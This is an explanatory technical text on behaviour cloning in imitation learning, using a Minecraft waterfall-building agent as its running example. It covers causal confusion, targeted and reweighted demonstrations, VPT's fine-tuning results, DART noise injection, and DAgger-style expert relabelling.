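ALVINN provided an early example. Pomerleau trained the network on a dirt road that was hard to make out but had a clear ditch along its right side. The network drove well with the ditch on its right, but when it drove back with the ditch on its left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it had learned only weak detectors for the road itself and had been steering mainly by the ditch.

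The signs that cause the most trouble in cloning are usually traces of the demonstrator's own earlier actions. In 2019, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine gave the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. A policy can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore pedestrians in the road. When the policy drives by itself, the light comes on only after it brakes, so it doesn't start braking.

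They called this *causal confusion*, and tested it by giving policies the previous action as an additional input. In the Atari tests, the previous action appeared as a number on the screen. Although it is useful for predicting what a demonstrator will do next, it made the policies perform worse when they had to act. Kanervisto and colleagues left memory out of their Minecraft agent partly because of this work.

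The training loss favours copying the previous action. If a player walks for stretches of 100 steps on average before doing something else, a policy that receives the previous action as input can give a 99 per cent probability to the same action continuing. Its average loss is then about 0.056 nats per step. A calibrated policy that receives only the picture and is right nine times out of ten has a loss of about 0.33 nats per step, almost six times as much, so the copying policy looks far better on held-out recordings.

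The copying policy has not learned when to stop walking. If it always takes the most likely action, it walks for the whole episode. If it samples its actions, it stops after 100 steps on average, whether or not it has reached a good place to build. To improve, it would have to learn to predict from the image when players stop, but that information mostly affects its loss at about one step in a hundred.

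In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues described the same fault in reverse, with cloned cars in a simulator that stopped and did not start again. They called this the *inertia problem* and traced it to the recordings, in which a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later, so the policy learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. To counteract this, they also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would have to use the features of the scene that determine how fast a car should go.

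The arithmetic is similar to that of the waterfall. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the policy makes 20 decisions a second, the driver sets off on one step out of 600. When the car is stopped, a policy that considers only its speed gives staying put a probability of 99.8 per cent. The policy could use the traffic light to decide when to go, but the light fills a tiny part of the picture and matters at a tiny fraction of the steps. If the policy always takes the most likely action, the car can stop once and never move again. The robot arm in Cowling's tests that never left its starting position may have failed for a similar reason.

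In Minecraft, the item in the agent's hand could act like the brake light. Players holding a water bucket on a ledge are often about to pour, and players holding planks are often about to place them. An agent that can see the item list can reduce its loss by learning "pour when holding a bucket" and "place when holding planks". These rules are accurate, but they apply only after the player has decided to build. In the recordings, that decision appears as the single step on which the player equips the item. An agent that misses this step walks on with the wrong item in its hand, and every later picture and item list then matches the recordings of people walking.

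Such an agent has learned how to build but not when to start. The 2021 baseline can't have made this mistake because it didn't use the item list, but a natural waterfall in the picture could have caused a similar one.

Pomerleau prevented this kind of copying in the original ALVINN. The network had to output whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings, and one of its inputs was the answer for the previous picture. The two answers were almost always the same, so the easiest solution was to copy the input. Early in training, Pomerleau therefore set that input to random values, so that copying was useless and the network had to determine the answer from the picture. Once it could do this, he gave it the true previous answer, which then helped it steer.

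A Minecraft team could similarly hide or scramble the item list for part of the training. It could also test for the habit directly by starting episodes on a suitable ledge, some with the bucket in the agent's hand and others with it put away. If the agent pours in most of the episodes that start with the bucket in hand and hardly any of the others, its main weakness is equipping the bucket, and more recordings of people who are already pouring will do little to fix it.

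A larger network won't necessarily avoid misleading cues, because they are just as predictive for it as for a small one. It does have more capacity to learn the weak visual evidence that explains the remaining loss, if the recordings contain enough switches. The cloned baseline from 2022 still built poorly despite starting from VPT, but its scores don't show whether it relied on the wrong cues, drifted into unfamiliar situations, or lacked examples of houses.

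## Collecting and reweighting data for the missing sub-task

A cloned agent that never pours water has seen very few pours, so an obvious remedy is to record more of them. *Targeted data collection* means recording new demonstrations of the sub-task that the agent omits. For the waterfall it could go like this:

1. **List the sub-tasks.** The player reaches high ground, equips the bucket, aims near an edge, pours, walks to a viewpoint, turns round and throws the snowball.
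2. **Count them in the recordings.** A script can find the pours from the item list, because each one turns a full bucket into an empty one.
3. **Watch rollouts and note the first sub-task that the agent misses.** An agent that never pours can't show whether it would have taken a good picture.
4. **Record short clips that start just before that sub-task.** For the pour, a player could load a saved world on a hilltop, with the bucket put away. If the bucket is already in the player's hand, the clips teach the agent to pour but not to equip.
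5. **Retrain on the old and new recordings together.** Training on the clips alone could make the network forget how to cross a hillside.
6. **Run the agent again,** and check the sub-tasks it could already do as well as the new one.

The last check needs many episodes. If the old agent reached a suitable ledge in 40 of 50 episodes and the new one does so in 35, the difference is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 9, so it could easily be due to chance.

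### How many clips it takes

Take 60 recordings like the invented one used earlier, each with 3,000 steps and one pour. Together they have 180,000 steps, of which 1 in 3,000 is a pour. Suppose players add $m$ clips of $c$ steps, each with one pour. To raise the share to 1 in 100, they need

$$\frac{60+m}{180{,}000+cm}=\frac{1}{100}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{174{,}000}{100-c}$$

| Length of each clip | Clips needed | Total length of the clips |
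|---|---|---|
| 1 second (20 steps) | 2,175 | 36 minutes |
| 2 seconds (40 steps) | 2,900 | 1.6 hours |
| 3 seconds (60 steps) | 4,350 | 3.6 hours |
| 4 seconds (80 steps) | 8,700 | 9.7 hours |
| 5 seconds (100 steps) | No number is enough | |

Equipping, aiming and pouring probably take about three seconds, so the realistic figure is about 4,350 clips. Baker and colleagues paid their Minecraft players $20 an hour. At that rate, and allowing another 30 seconds per clip for loading the world, collecting the clips would take about 40 hours and cost only about $800.

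The 1 in 100 figure is arbitrary, though. Recording 200 clips would take under two hours. They would raise the share only to 1 in 738, but they would more than quadruple the number of pours, from 60 to 260, and could show 200 new ledges.

Whoever records the clips can also change what the network has to predict by asking players to pour as soon as they have aimed. If the pause before the pour shrinks from three seconds to half a second, a memoryless policy's best estimate of the chance of pouring at each step rises from 1 in 60 to 1 in 10.

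Some clips should show a player with a bucket looking down from a ledge that is unsuitable for a waterfall, then walking on. Otherwise the network may learn to pour water whenever it looks down from a height. Other clips should continue until the player throws the snowball to take the picture, so that the new data doesn't only show hilltops where nobody takes one.

### Giving the same clips more weight

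A cheaper option is to record 200 clips and make each one count for more. *Reweighting* gives every step its own weight $w_i$ in the loss:

$$L_w(\theta)=\frac{\sum_{i} w_i\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a_i\mid o_i)\right]}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

*Resampling* leaves the loss unchanged and draws step $i$ for training with probability $w_i/\sum_j w_j$. On average, resampling and weighting the loss update the network in the same direction. When the weights are large, resampling gives steadier updates because the network trains on the rare steps often, instead of receiving an occasional very large update. If 1 in 100 sampled steps is a pour, about 27 per cent of 32-step batches contain at least one, compared with about 1 per cent at the original rate.

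Giving every step of the 200 three-second clips a weight of 21.75 makes pours exactly 1 in 100 of the weighted data. The clips then account for 59 per cent of training. Weighting the 200 clips this way has the same effect on this average as recording 4,350 clips.

But the network still trains on only 200 extra pours, each about 22 times as often. If none of the clips shows a ledge in a snowy forest, increasing their weight doesn't add one. A large network can also lower its loss on the repeated clips by memorising them, which is a likely reason why resampling did almost nothing for the robot arm tested by Zhu and colleagues.

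Reweighting is more likely to help with pouring the water, which nearly every waterfall recording includes. The evidence from Minecraft is slight. Voggite's 2022 agent, which gave rare actions extra weight, beat the cloned baseline on the waterfall task, but its hand-coded triggers may explain most of the improvement.

### An agent that pours everywhere

The risk in reweighting depends on which steps get the extra weight. Suppose that a team gives a weight of $w$ to the pours alone and leaves every other step at 1. Among $n$ steps that look identical to the policy, of which $k$ are pours, the loss is now smallest at

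$$p_w=\frac{wk}{wk+(n-k)}$$

instead of $k/n$. The weight multiplies the odds of pouring by $w$ in every situation, suitable or not. Here is what that does to a policy that has learned only the base rate and to one that can recognise the right three seconds:

| Weight on pours | Base-rate policy: chance of pouring at each step | Base-rate policy: pours per 3,000 steps if it samples | Three-second policy: chance at each of the right steps |
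|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 1 | 1.7% |
| 30 | 1.0% | 30 | 34% |
| 60 | 2.0% | 59 | 50.4% |
| 3,000 | 50.01% | 1,500 | 98% |

At a weight of 60, an agent that always takes the most likely action begins to pour in the right place, if it recognises the place. An agent that has learned only the base rate and samples its actions tries to pour 59 times an episode, across the hillside. At a weight of 3,000, even an agent that has learned only the base rate pours at every step if it always takes the most likely action.

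A team can undo the distortion after training by dividing the probability of each action by its weight and rescaling so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi(a\mid o)=\frac{\pi_w(a\mid o)/w_a}{\sum_b \pi_w(b\mid o)/w_b}$$

With a weight of 30, this correction turns the three-second policy's 34 per cent back into 1.7 per cent. The weights may still have helped the network learn to recognise the ledge. After the correction, the team can decide separately how readily the agent should pour. A rule such as "pour whenever the corrected probability exceeds 1 per cent" makes the three-second policy pour at the right ledge, while the base-rate policy, at 0.03 per cent, never pours.

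(Deleting idle steps, as Baker and colleagues did, amounts to giving one action a weight of zero. Nobody can correct for that afterwards, because the formula would divide by zero.)

The same correction would be a mistake if the team had weighted whole clips. Each clip contains both the pour and the steps before it, so extra weight doesn't change the ratio between them. A policy that recognises the ledge should still give the pour a probability of 1 in 60. The overall share of pours has risen about 30-fold, but dividing the odds by 30 would cut the probability on the ledge to about 1 in 1,800, and the policy would again omit the pour. A policy that doesn't recognise the ledge may have learned the new base rate of 1 in 100, in which case it will pour far too often.

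Measuring the problem on ordinary recordings kept out of training is safer. If players poured on 1 step in 3,000 in those recordings and the policy predicts 1 in 100 on average, the team can lower the policy's odds of pouring until its average prediction matches the players' rate. Six held-out recordings contain only about six pours, so the adjustment will be rough. The team should also check the probabilities on good ledges separately, since one adjustment for all situations can suppress the pours the team wants to keep.

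### OpenAI's house recordings

The largest test of targeted recordings in Minecraft is VPT, a network that OpenAI trained by behaviour cloning on internet videos. Since a video doesn't show which keys the player pressed, Baker and colleagues first paid players to record about 2,000 hours of play with their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that works out each action from the frames before and after it. Working out an action this way is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result.

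On held-out recordings, the model got 90.6 per cent of key presses right and explained 97 per cent of the variation in mouse movements. These are averages over ordinary play, so they are weak evidence of how reliably it would label a pour. The team found about 270,000 hours of video, filtered out material such as other game modes and pictures of the player's face, and labelled the remaining 70,000 hours. Cloning the behaviour in these videos took nine days on 720 graphics processors and produced a network with half a billion weights.

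The resulting agent could chop trees, swim, hunt and climb by jumping and placing blocks under its feet. It also made crafting tables, which take a proficient player about 50 seconds from the start of a game. Over 2,500 hour-long episodes, it made an average of 0.19 tables an hour, while the paid players made 5.44. The gap may be partly because people in the internet videos it learned from made tables less often than the paid players did. The paid players were sometimes told to start a new world every 30 minutes, and they needed another table each time.

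The team then trained the network further on one of two smaller sets:

| | Early-game videos | House recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Internet videos with descriptions such as "new world", first five minutes only | Paid players with ten minutes to build a basic house |
| Size | About 3,000 hours | About 420 hours, costing about $8,000 |
| Action labels | Estimated by the inverse dynamics model | Recorded from the players |
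| Crafting tables | 2.5 times as many | 213 times as many |
| Planks | 6.1 times | 59 times |
| Logs | 4.3 times | 7 times |
| All crafting | 5.5 times | 59 times |
| New behaviour | None seen | Wooden and stone tools |

The early-game videos were already part of the 70,000 hours, so training on them mostly gave more weight to examples the network had seen. It made the agent better at what it could already do. The house recordings were new, and after training on them the agent began to make wooden tools, which requires placing a crafting table and opening it. Kanervisto's diamond-hunting agents had rarely managed to place the table. This fits the view that extra weight can't replace new examples, but the house recordings may also have helped because they had accurate labels and came from the same version of the game the agent played.

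The 213-fold gain is in the number of crafting tables, and the two 59-fold gains are in the numbers of planks and of crafted items of all kinds, so none of them measures house building. OpenAI says on its website that it hoped the house recordings would improve early skills such as making tables. It also reports that "sometimes we even see some rudimentary shelter construction", but doesn't say how often. The agent gathered and crafted more, but there is no evidence that it could reliably finish a house.

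The agent may have crafted too much. If the 213-fold increase applies to the earlier rate of 0.19 tables an hour, the agent made about 40 an hour, roughly seven times as many as the paid players, although one is enough to build a house. Every house recording began in a new world and stopped within 20 minutes, and many players spent the first two minutes making tools. An agent that copies these recordings for an hour might keep acting as if the game had just begun.

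Fine-tuning on the house recordings also relied on the earlier training. When Baker and colleagues fine-tuned networks first trained on less video, the agents made far fewer tables and wooden tools, and only the network first trained on all 70,000 hours made stone tools. That network was also about seven times as large as the others, so the amount of video doesn't explain the whole difference. The team trained each network only once.

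### A held-out loss that pointed the wrong way

During VPT's first round of training, the loss on held-out internet videos kept falling. But the loss on the paid players' recordings, which this network never trained on, began to rise after 7 of the 30 passes through the data. Although that would normally be a reason to stop, the agent's results in the game didn't get worse, and later versions did better than earlier ones after the team fine-tuned them on the house recordings.

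Network size also had a surprising effect. Before fine-tuning, the smallest of three networks, with 71 million weights, had the highest loss on internet videos but the lowest on the paid players' recordings. It was also the best at crafting, and even made a few wooden tools. After fine-tuning on house-building data, the order reversed, and the largest network had the lowest loss and played best.

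Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had fitted too closely to the look of internet videos, and that a little training on recordings from their own version of the game corrected this, though they call the evidence inconclusive. A team choosing a network to train on waterfall clips should therefore fine-tune each candidate briefly and watch it play, since the ranking of candidates before fine-tuning may be misleading.

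### Disturbing the player on purpose

More demonstrations of pours on tidy ledges won't teach an agent to recover from mistakes, and good players make too few mistakes for it to learn from. One way to address this is to cause mistakes deliberately. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds small random disturbances to the controls while a person demonstrates a task, so the person has to correct for them. The policy learns from the actions the person intended, not from the disturbances.

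The disturbances should be about as large as the errors that the trained policy will make. DART therefore starts with some ordinary demonstrations, trains a policy on them, and measures how it differs from the demonstrator. If the demonstrator chooses from a fixed list of actions, the software replaces that choice with a random other one at a rate of

$$\hat\epsilon=\frac{1}{H}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat\pi(o_t)\neq a_t\right]\right]$$

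where $H$ is the number of steps, $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action and $\hat\pi(o_t)$ is the policy's. This is simply the share of steps on which the two disagree. For continuous controls, the software adds random noise with the same pattern as the policy's errors, so a joint that the policy controls badly gets larger disturbances.

In the test on a real robot, four people taught it to push objects aside in a cupboard until it had a clear path to a mustard bottle. They gave 40 demonstrations for each method, the first 10 without noise. Because a policy trained on so little data would make larger errors on its own than on the demonstrations, the team scaled the noise to three or six times the measured error. The robot succeeded 49 per cent of the time when trained without noise, 79 per cent with the smaller noise and 72 per cent with the larger. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the larger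 noise may have been too much for the demonstrators, but with four people and 20 attempts for each policy, the 7-point gap could be chance. A separate program did the grasping, so the improvement was in clearing the path.

They also compared DART with DAgger, a method in which an expert labels situations that the policy itself has reached. On a simulated humanoid, DART performed as well as DAgger in a third of the computing time. While collecting data, DART lowered the demonstrator's reward by 5 per cent, whereas the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80 per cent less than the demonstrator. Noise of equal size in every direction worked poorly, so the matching seems to matter.

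The formula for $\hat\epsilon$ would need changing for Minecraft, where most disagreements are harmless. If a policy chose a different action from the player on one step in ten, the software would press a random key twice a second, and eventually it would throw the snowball and end the episode. Disturbing only the aim, just before a player places a block, would make more sense. The average house recording from 2022 has about 180 right clicks. If those are placements and the software spoils one in 20, each recording would contain nine misplaced blocks, and 60 recordings would contain about 540 repairs. The recordings would be longer, and some players would be annoyed.

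Disturbances wouldn't help much if an agent reaches good ledges but never pours, since they don't add examples of pouring. They also don't help when the policy can match the demonstrator perfectly and has enough data, as Laskey and colleagues point out. With 40 to 80 recordings of a house, no Minecraft team meets those conditions.

### Making new demonstrations from old ones

Software can also vary the recordings after they are made. While training the inverse dynamics model, Baker and colleagues randomly changed the colours and brightness of the videos, rotated them by up to two degrees and shifted them by up to two pixels. Changes like these stop a network from relying on an exact shade of green, but they don't add examples of different ledges.

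Mirroring goes a little further. Flipping each picture from left to right and swapping the left and right movements would turn a wall that runs left into one that runs right, with almost no extra work. The labels would still be correct, as they were when Pomerleau shifted his road pictures.

Blending two recordings would not work in Minecraft, because there is no action halfway between walking and pouring. Zhu and colleagues rule it out for robots because the average of two movements may be physically impossible. They instead pasted objects from rare tasks into recordings of common ones, and this still beat ordinary training after they shuffled which tasks were rare. In the simulator they could swap the object directly, but on the real robot they had to find it in the image and paint the new one over it.

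The easier option is possible in Minecraft. A program could replay a recording of a house being built on the same ground, replacing the wooden blocks with sandstone and changing the surrounding village to match. The recorded key presses would still work because both kinds of block are the same size. Loose sand wouldn't work because it falls when nothing supports it. This would turn plains recordings into more examples of desert houses, though the houses would have plains-style roofs. It also couldn't produce a house on a slope, where the player would have pressed different keys.

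### Choosing what to record next

Teams with a limited budget have to choose which new situations players should demonstrate. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) divides the differences between situations into factors, such as lighting or table texture, and predicts how much the policy would improve with more demonstrations varying each one. For the house, the factors might be the type of village and the steepness of the ground. In the paper's tests, each new demonstration changes only one factor, so a house that is difficult because of the combination of slope and desert would need a wider search.

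*GUILD* (2026) also treats collection as an optimisation problem, dividing a fixed number of demonstrations among tasks and environments. It needs a small set of examples from the situations where the policy will be used. This is a reasonable requirement for a robot in a known kitchen, but in Minecraft someone would have to find villages that represent all the others.

The alternative is to start from failures. *Mulligan* (2026) records 100 or 200 demonstrations first, then adds 50 or 100 per round. Part of each round, up to a limit, starts from situations where the policy has just failed, and the rest starts from situations the recordings don't yet cover. The limit prevents known failures from using up the whole budget while new ones go unnoticed. *Mulligan* also uses what it calls counterfactual demonstrations, because a correction that begins after a mistake shows how to recover but not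 what the policy should have done instead.

*DISEIL*, which spreads new demonstrations across types of failure, addresses a related form of waste. Many methods collect demonstrations wherever the policy seems uncertain, but an uncertainty score for one moment doesn't show whether two failures have the same cause. A team could therefore record 20 clips of people correcting their aim and none of people equipping the bucket. *DISEIL* got good results, but every task was simulated, mostly with programs as demonstrators, and it sorted failures using simulator information that a camera can't provide. It also counted demonstrations rather than the effort of recording them, so a three-second pour would count the same as a six-minute house.

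### Choosing what to keep

Other methods decide which existing recordings deserve a place in training. Several use *influence functions*, which estimate what would happen if one step had slightly more weight. In the form given by *ATHENA* (2026), with the symbols slightly changed, the influence of a training step $z$ on some quantity $f$ is

$$\Psi(z)=-\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,C^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$$

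Here $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z)$ is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on that step, $\nabla_\theta f$ is the direction that raises $f$, and $C$ describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. For a network the size of VPT, $C$ would have about $2.5\times10^{17}$ entries, so practical methods have to approximate it.

The choice of $f$ determines whether this helps with a rare action. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) considers the effect on held-out loss. If that loss is averaged over ordinary waterfall recordings, a clip of a pour will seem to have almost no value, because learning the pour hardly changes the average. A team could instead measure the loss only on held-out clips of the pour.

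*CUPID* (2025) estimates how each demonstration affects the policy's success in rollouts, and uses these estimates to remove old demonstrations or choose among new ones. ATHENA builds on the same idea for larger robot models that do many tasks. Success in rollouts matches the goal for a waterfall agent more closely, but the method needs rollouts that vary in success. If the agent never makes a waterfall and success is the only measure, every rollout scores zero and there is no way to estimate which demonstrations helped. Scoring each completed sub-task would help, once the agent has completed at least a few. Even then the estimates can be noisy, and *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) suggests using techniques from reinforcement learning to reduce the noise.

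Filtering by influence score can also remove every example of a rare behaviour, because each recording is scored separately. If only two players levelled the ground before building, either recording may look dispensable while the other remains, so the filter may remove both. Before deleting anything, a team should count the examples of each sub-task in the recordings it plans to keep.

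## Having an expert relabel what the agent did

Even a well-chosen new demonstration shows situations that a player reached, while a cloned agent gets into trouble in situations that it reaches by itself. *Interactive relabelling* lets the agent play and then has an expert give the right action for whatever it encountered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced the standard algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

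1. Record an expert doing the task and train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy play, and store the situations it reaches.
3. Have the expert give the action they would have taken in each of these situations.
4. Add the situations and the expert's actions to the data from all earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.
6. After the last round, keep the policy that did best in validation.

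The agent learns to copy the expert's labels rather than its own actions. If it puts a block in the wrong place, the training data gain an image of the crooked wall, labelled with what the expert would do about it.

Ross and colleagues also let the expert choose some actions during rollouts, with a probability that shrinks from round to round. An early policy may play so badly that it mostly reaches situations a better policy never would, and the expert's actions lead the episode to more useful ones.

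### Why recoverable mistakes cost less

The worst-case loss for cloning grows with the square of the episode's length. To get a better bound, Ross and colleagues imagine the agent playing the first part of an episode and the expert playing the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the result only if the agent chooses a different action from the expert at that step.

Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability of such a disagreement at step $t$, in the situations that the agent itself reaches, and let $\epsilon$ be its average over the episode. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert plays on from there. It takes $H$ moves to shift the handover from the start of an episode to the end, so

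$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H} u\,\epsilon_t \;=\; u\,\epsilon H$$

In the earlier example, an episode lasts 3,000 steps and the agent makes one mistake in 10,000. If the expert can recover from any mistake by losing 20 steps, the agent loses at most 6 steps per episode, compared with 900 under the bound for cloning. However, the lower bound depends on the error rate in situations the agent reaches, whereas cloning keeps the error rate low in situations the expert reaches. This is why DAgger collects labels in the agent's situations.

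If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, $u$ is as large as $H$ and the bound is quadratic in $H$ again. A Minecraft player can remove a misplaced block or scoop up badly placed water in a few seconds, so those mistakes have a small $u$. But throwing the snowball too early ends the episode, and even an expert can't recover from that.

After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, DAgger is guaranteed to have produced at least one policy that loses no more than $uH\epsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds. This assumes unlimited rollouts in each round. With only a few per round, the number of rounds needed rises to about $u^2H^2$, which is over a billion for a 1,680-step waterfall episode with $u = 20$. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which is shaped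 like a bowl with a single lowest point, and the loss of a neural network doesn't have that shape. So the theorem explains why relabelling should help but gives no useful estimate of how much relabelling a Minecraft agent needs.

### Racing karts and Mario

In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues tested it in *Super Tux Kart* on a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert gave the right joystick position for each picture. The policy was a linear formula that steered five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels.

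Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled pictures. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after 15 it never did. At five pictures a second, 15 laps took about 50 minutes. The cloned policy didn't improve as the expert recorded more laps, because those laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell also collected labels in the learner's situations, but mixed many policies at random. With that method, the kart still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

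The second test was *Super Mario Bros.*, with stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each method received 5,000 new labels per round. Cloning again stopped improving. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario pressed against one, and the cloned Mario often got stuck there. DAgger collected labels for those moments and learned to get free.

Its best version travelled 3,030 units on average, still well short of a full stage. In that version, the expert chose half the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. A version in which the agent played alone from the second round onwards averaged 2,980. Ross and colleagues suggest that the small difference arose because an agent playing alone filled the early data with pictures of Mario stuck in one place.

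The Mario expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, so it could label 100,000 situations. Nobody has such a program for building beautiful waterfalls. The expert in the kart test was a person, but they only had to give one number per picture.

### Marking the waterfalls the agent missed

The BASALT organisers listed a similar idea on AIcrowd as a way to improve their baseline. People would watch the agent's rollouts, find moments when it was in a good spot, and say "you should have made a waterfall at this point". The organisers hadn't tried it. They pointed to a version for robots, which would need significant changes, and a version for Mario, which partly relied on game information that the competition's rules didn't allow.

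A demonstration contains one pour, because the player then moves on to the photograph. An agent that doesn't pour keeps walking, so an expert can label the missed pour at every good ledge it passes. Suppose the agent passes six good ledges in a 3,000-step rollout and spends two seconds (40 steps) at each. Labelling all of those steps "pour" gives 240 labels. The table compares 20 such rollouts with 60 invented demonstrations of the same length, again treating the pour as a single yes-or-no choice.

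| | 60 demonstrations | 20 marked rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| Steps labelled "pour" | 60 | 4,800 |
| Different ledges with a pour | 60 | 120 |
| Loss per step for a policy that knows only the old base rate | 0.003 nats | 0.64 nats |

In the relabelled rollouts, a policy that never learns when to pour has a loss of about 8 nats at each of 240 steps per episode, so the omission adds over 200 times as much loss per step as it does in the demonstrations. This increase doesn't require anyone to choose a weight for the pouring action.

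The marks also change what the policy should do on a ledge. If players pour on one in every 60 of their steps on a ledge, adding the marked steps brings the total to 4,860 pours in 8,400 steps, or 58 per cent. Even an agent that always takes the most likely action would then pour, as long as it recognises the ledge.

The 4,800 labels are much less varied than 4,800 separate examples would be, because each ledge supplies 40 nearly identical pictures. Per ledge, marking takes about as long as recording targeted clips. Watching the 20 rollouts takes 50 minutes and yields 120 ledges, while recording 200 short clips on 200 ledges would take just under two hours. The marked ledges have the advantage that the agent reached them by itself, so it is likely to reach similar ones again.

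The competition allowed 10 hours of human feedback across all four tasks. A quarter of that would cover 60 rollouts at normal speed, or three rounds of 20. AIcrowd's rules said remote contractors would give the feedback and might find it particularly hard to play Minecraft well over their connection. Marking a video doesn't depend on a fast connection, so it is more practical under those rules than having contractors play.

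However, expert labels can't make up for an agent's lack of memory. When the agent sees a waterfall, the right label is "take the picture" if the agent made it and "keep looking for a ledge" if it is natural. The 2021 baseline could hardly tell the two apart, so more labels would only teach it how often each one is right.

### One missing step at a time

Making a waterfall takes several actions. An agent holding a snowball has to equip the bucket, aim and press "use". The expert labels only the situations the agent reaches, so until the agent equips the bucket, the correct label on every ledge is "equip". The expert can label aiming and pouring only once a retrained agent has the bucket in its hand, and walking to a viewpoint only once an agent has poured. Relabelling may therefore need several rounds to repair one short sequence.

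The delay can be much worse for a house. If the agent never builds a wall, its rollouts never reach a point where it could add a roof. The expert can then label thousands of steps with advice about the first row of blocks without adding any examples of roof building to those in the original demonstrations.

Suppose a house has three stages before the roof, and the agent gets through each with probability 0.3. It reaches the roof in 2.7 per cent of episodes. At 391 seconds per episode, the average length of the 2022 house demonstrations, 100 rollouts would take about 11 hours and reach the roof about three times. Starting each rollout from a saved world with finished walls would give 100 attempts at the roof in 2.7 hours, if the roof takes a quarter of the building time.

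The saved worlds shouldn't all come from good players, because a roof policy that has seen only straight walls may fail on the agent's crooked ones. A team could start some episodes from walls built by people and others from the best walls the agent has built, and save new ones as the agent improves. The team should still run full episodes, since success at each stage doesn't show that the agent can move from one stage to the next.

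Robot teams use similar ideas over shorter periods. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a system that stores the last five seconds of a robot's movements. When the operator expects a failure, they choose a moment in that recording for the robot to return to, so the correction begins before the error has grown. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest. Its developer concentrated corrections on the starting positions where the policy tended to fail, but left out those harder than the contest's rules allowed.

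*Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that operators working with real objects can't reliably recreate a failure, so they have to correct it at the first attempt. In its Tower of Hanoi task, the operator made a precise insertion only about 40 per cent of the time at the default control setting. Corrections succeeded more often when the same hand movement moved the robot less. In Minecraft, by contrast, a team can save the game world just before a mistake and let the expert try the repair several times.

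### Naming keys for a game you aren't playing

Under the organisers' proposal, the expert gives a rough judgment about a place, but in full DAgger the expert has to give the exact action at every step. In Minecraft, each action is a set of keys and a mouse movement, and the agent acts 20 times a second. If a person took five seconds to label each step, a 3,000-step rollout would take over four hours, and the competition's whole feedback budget would cover fewer than two and a half rollouts.

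The labels might also be poor, because people steer and aim by watching the effect of what they have just done. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (2023) notes that the lack of this feedback makes recordings hard to label afterwards and can make a robot learn worse. Someone looking at a still frame may know that the agent should turn left but not whether by two degrees or six.

Labels can also vary for good reasons. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people act on what they remember as well as what they see, so they can give the same situation different labels. A builder who has just decided to put a door on the left will label an empty stretch of wall differently from one who hasn't.

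Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that when software randomly switches control between an expert and an agent, the controls seem to lag for the expert. Expert drivers may then overcorrect, and the agent learns from the overcorrection.

Software could do some of the translation. A person could click on the block where the water should go, and a program could convert its distance from the crosshair into a camera movement. If the bucket isn't in the agent's hand, the program could supply "equip" instead. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* uses spoken feedback to relabel the stretch before a person stepped in, even if that person never touches the controls. A Minecraft version would still have to turn feedback such as "You should have made a waterfall" into keys and mouse movements.

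### Taking over the controls

In Kelly and colleagues' HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the agent acts until the expert sees it getting into trouble. The expert then takes full control, brings the agent back to safety and hands back control. HG-DAgger adds only the expert's actions during these recoveries to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked vehicles on a two-lane road. Each method started from the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, and then received about 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. For behaviour cloning, these came from more ordinary demonstrations, so the comparison controls for the amount of new data. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than cloning or DAgger. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, when the agent had more control, and the researchers suspect that the drivers'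 labels had got worse.

Kelly and colleagues also tested the methods on a real car among simulated obstacles. Over the first 5,000 recorded steps for each method, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger did neither. They say there was too little real driving to draw firm conclusions.

On a Minecraft ledge, a recorded takeover would be much like a targeted clip, except that the agent chose the ledge. The person equips the bucket, aims, pours and gives back control. This records the whole sequence, so the team doesn't have to wait for the agent to learn "equip" before it can teach "pour". But the clip contains only one pour, so it lacks the repeated labels that made the penalty for the omission so large in the marked rollouts. A team could use takeovers to show the sequence and marks to show where it should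 start.

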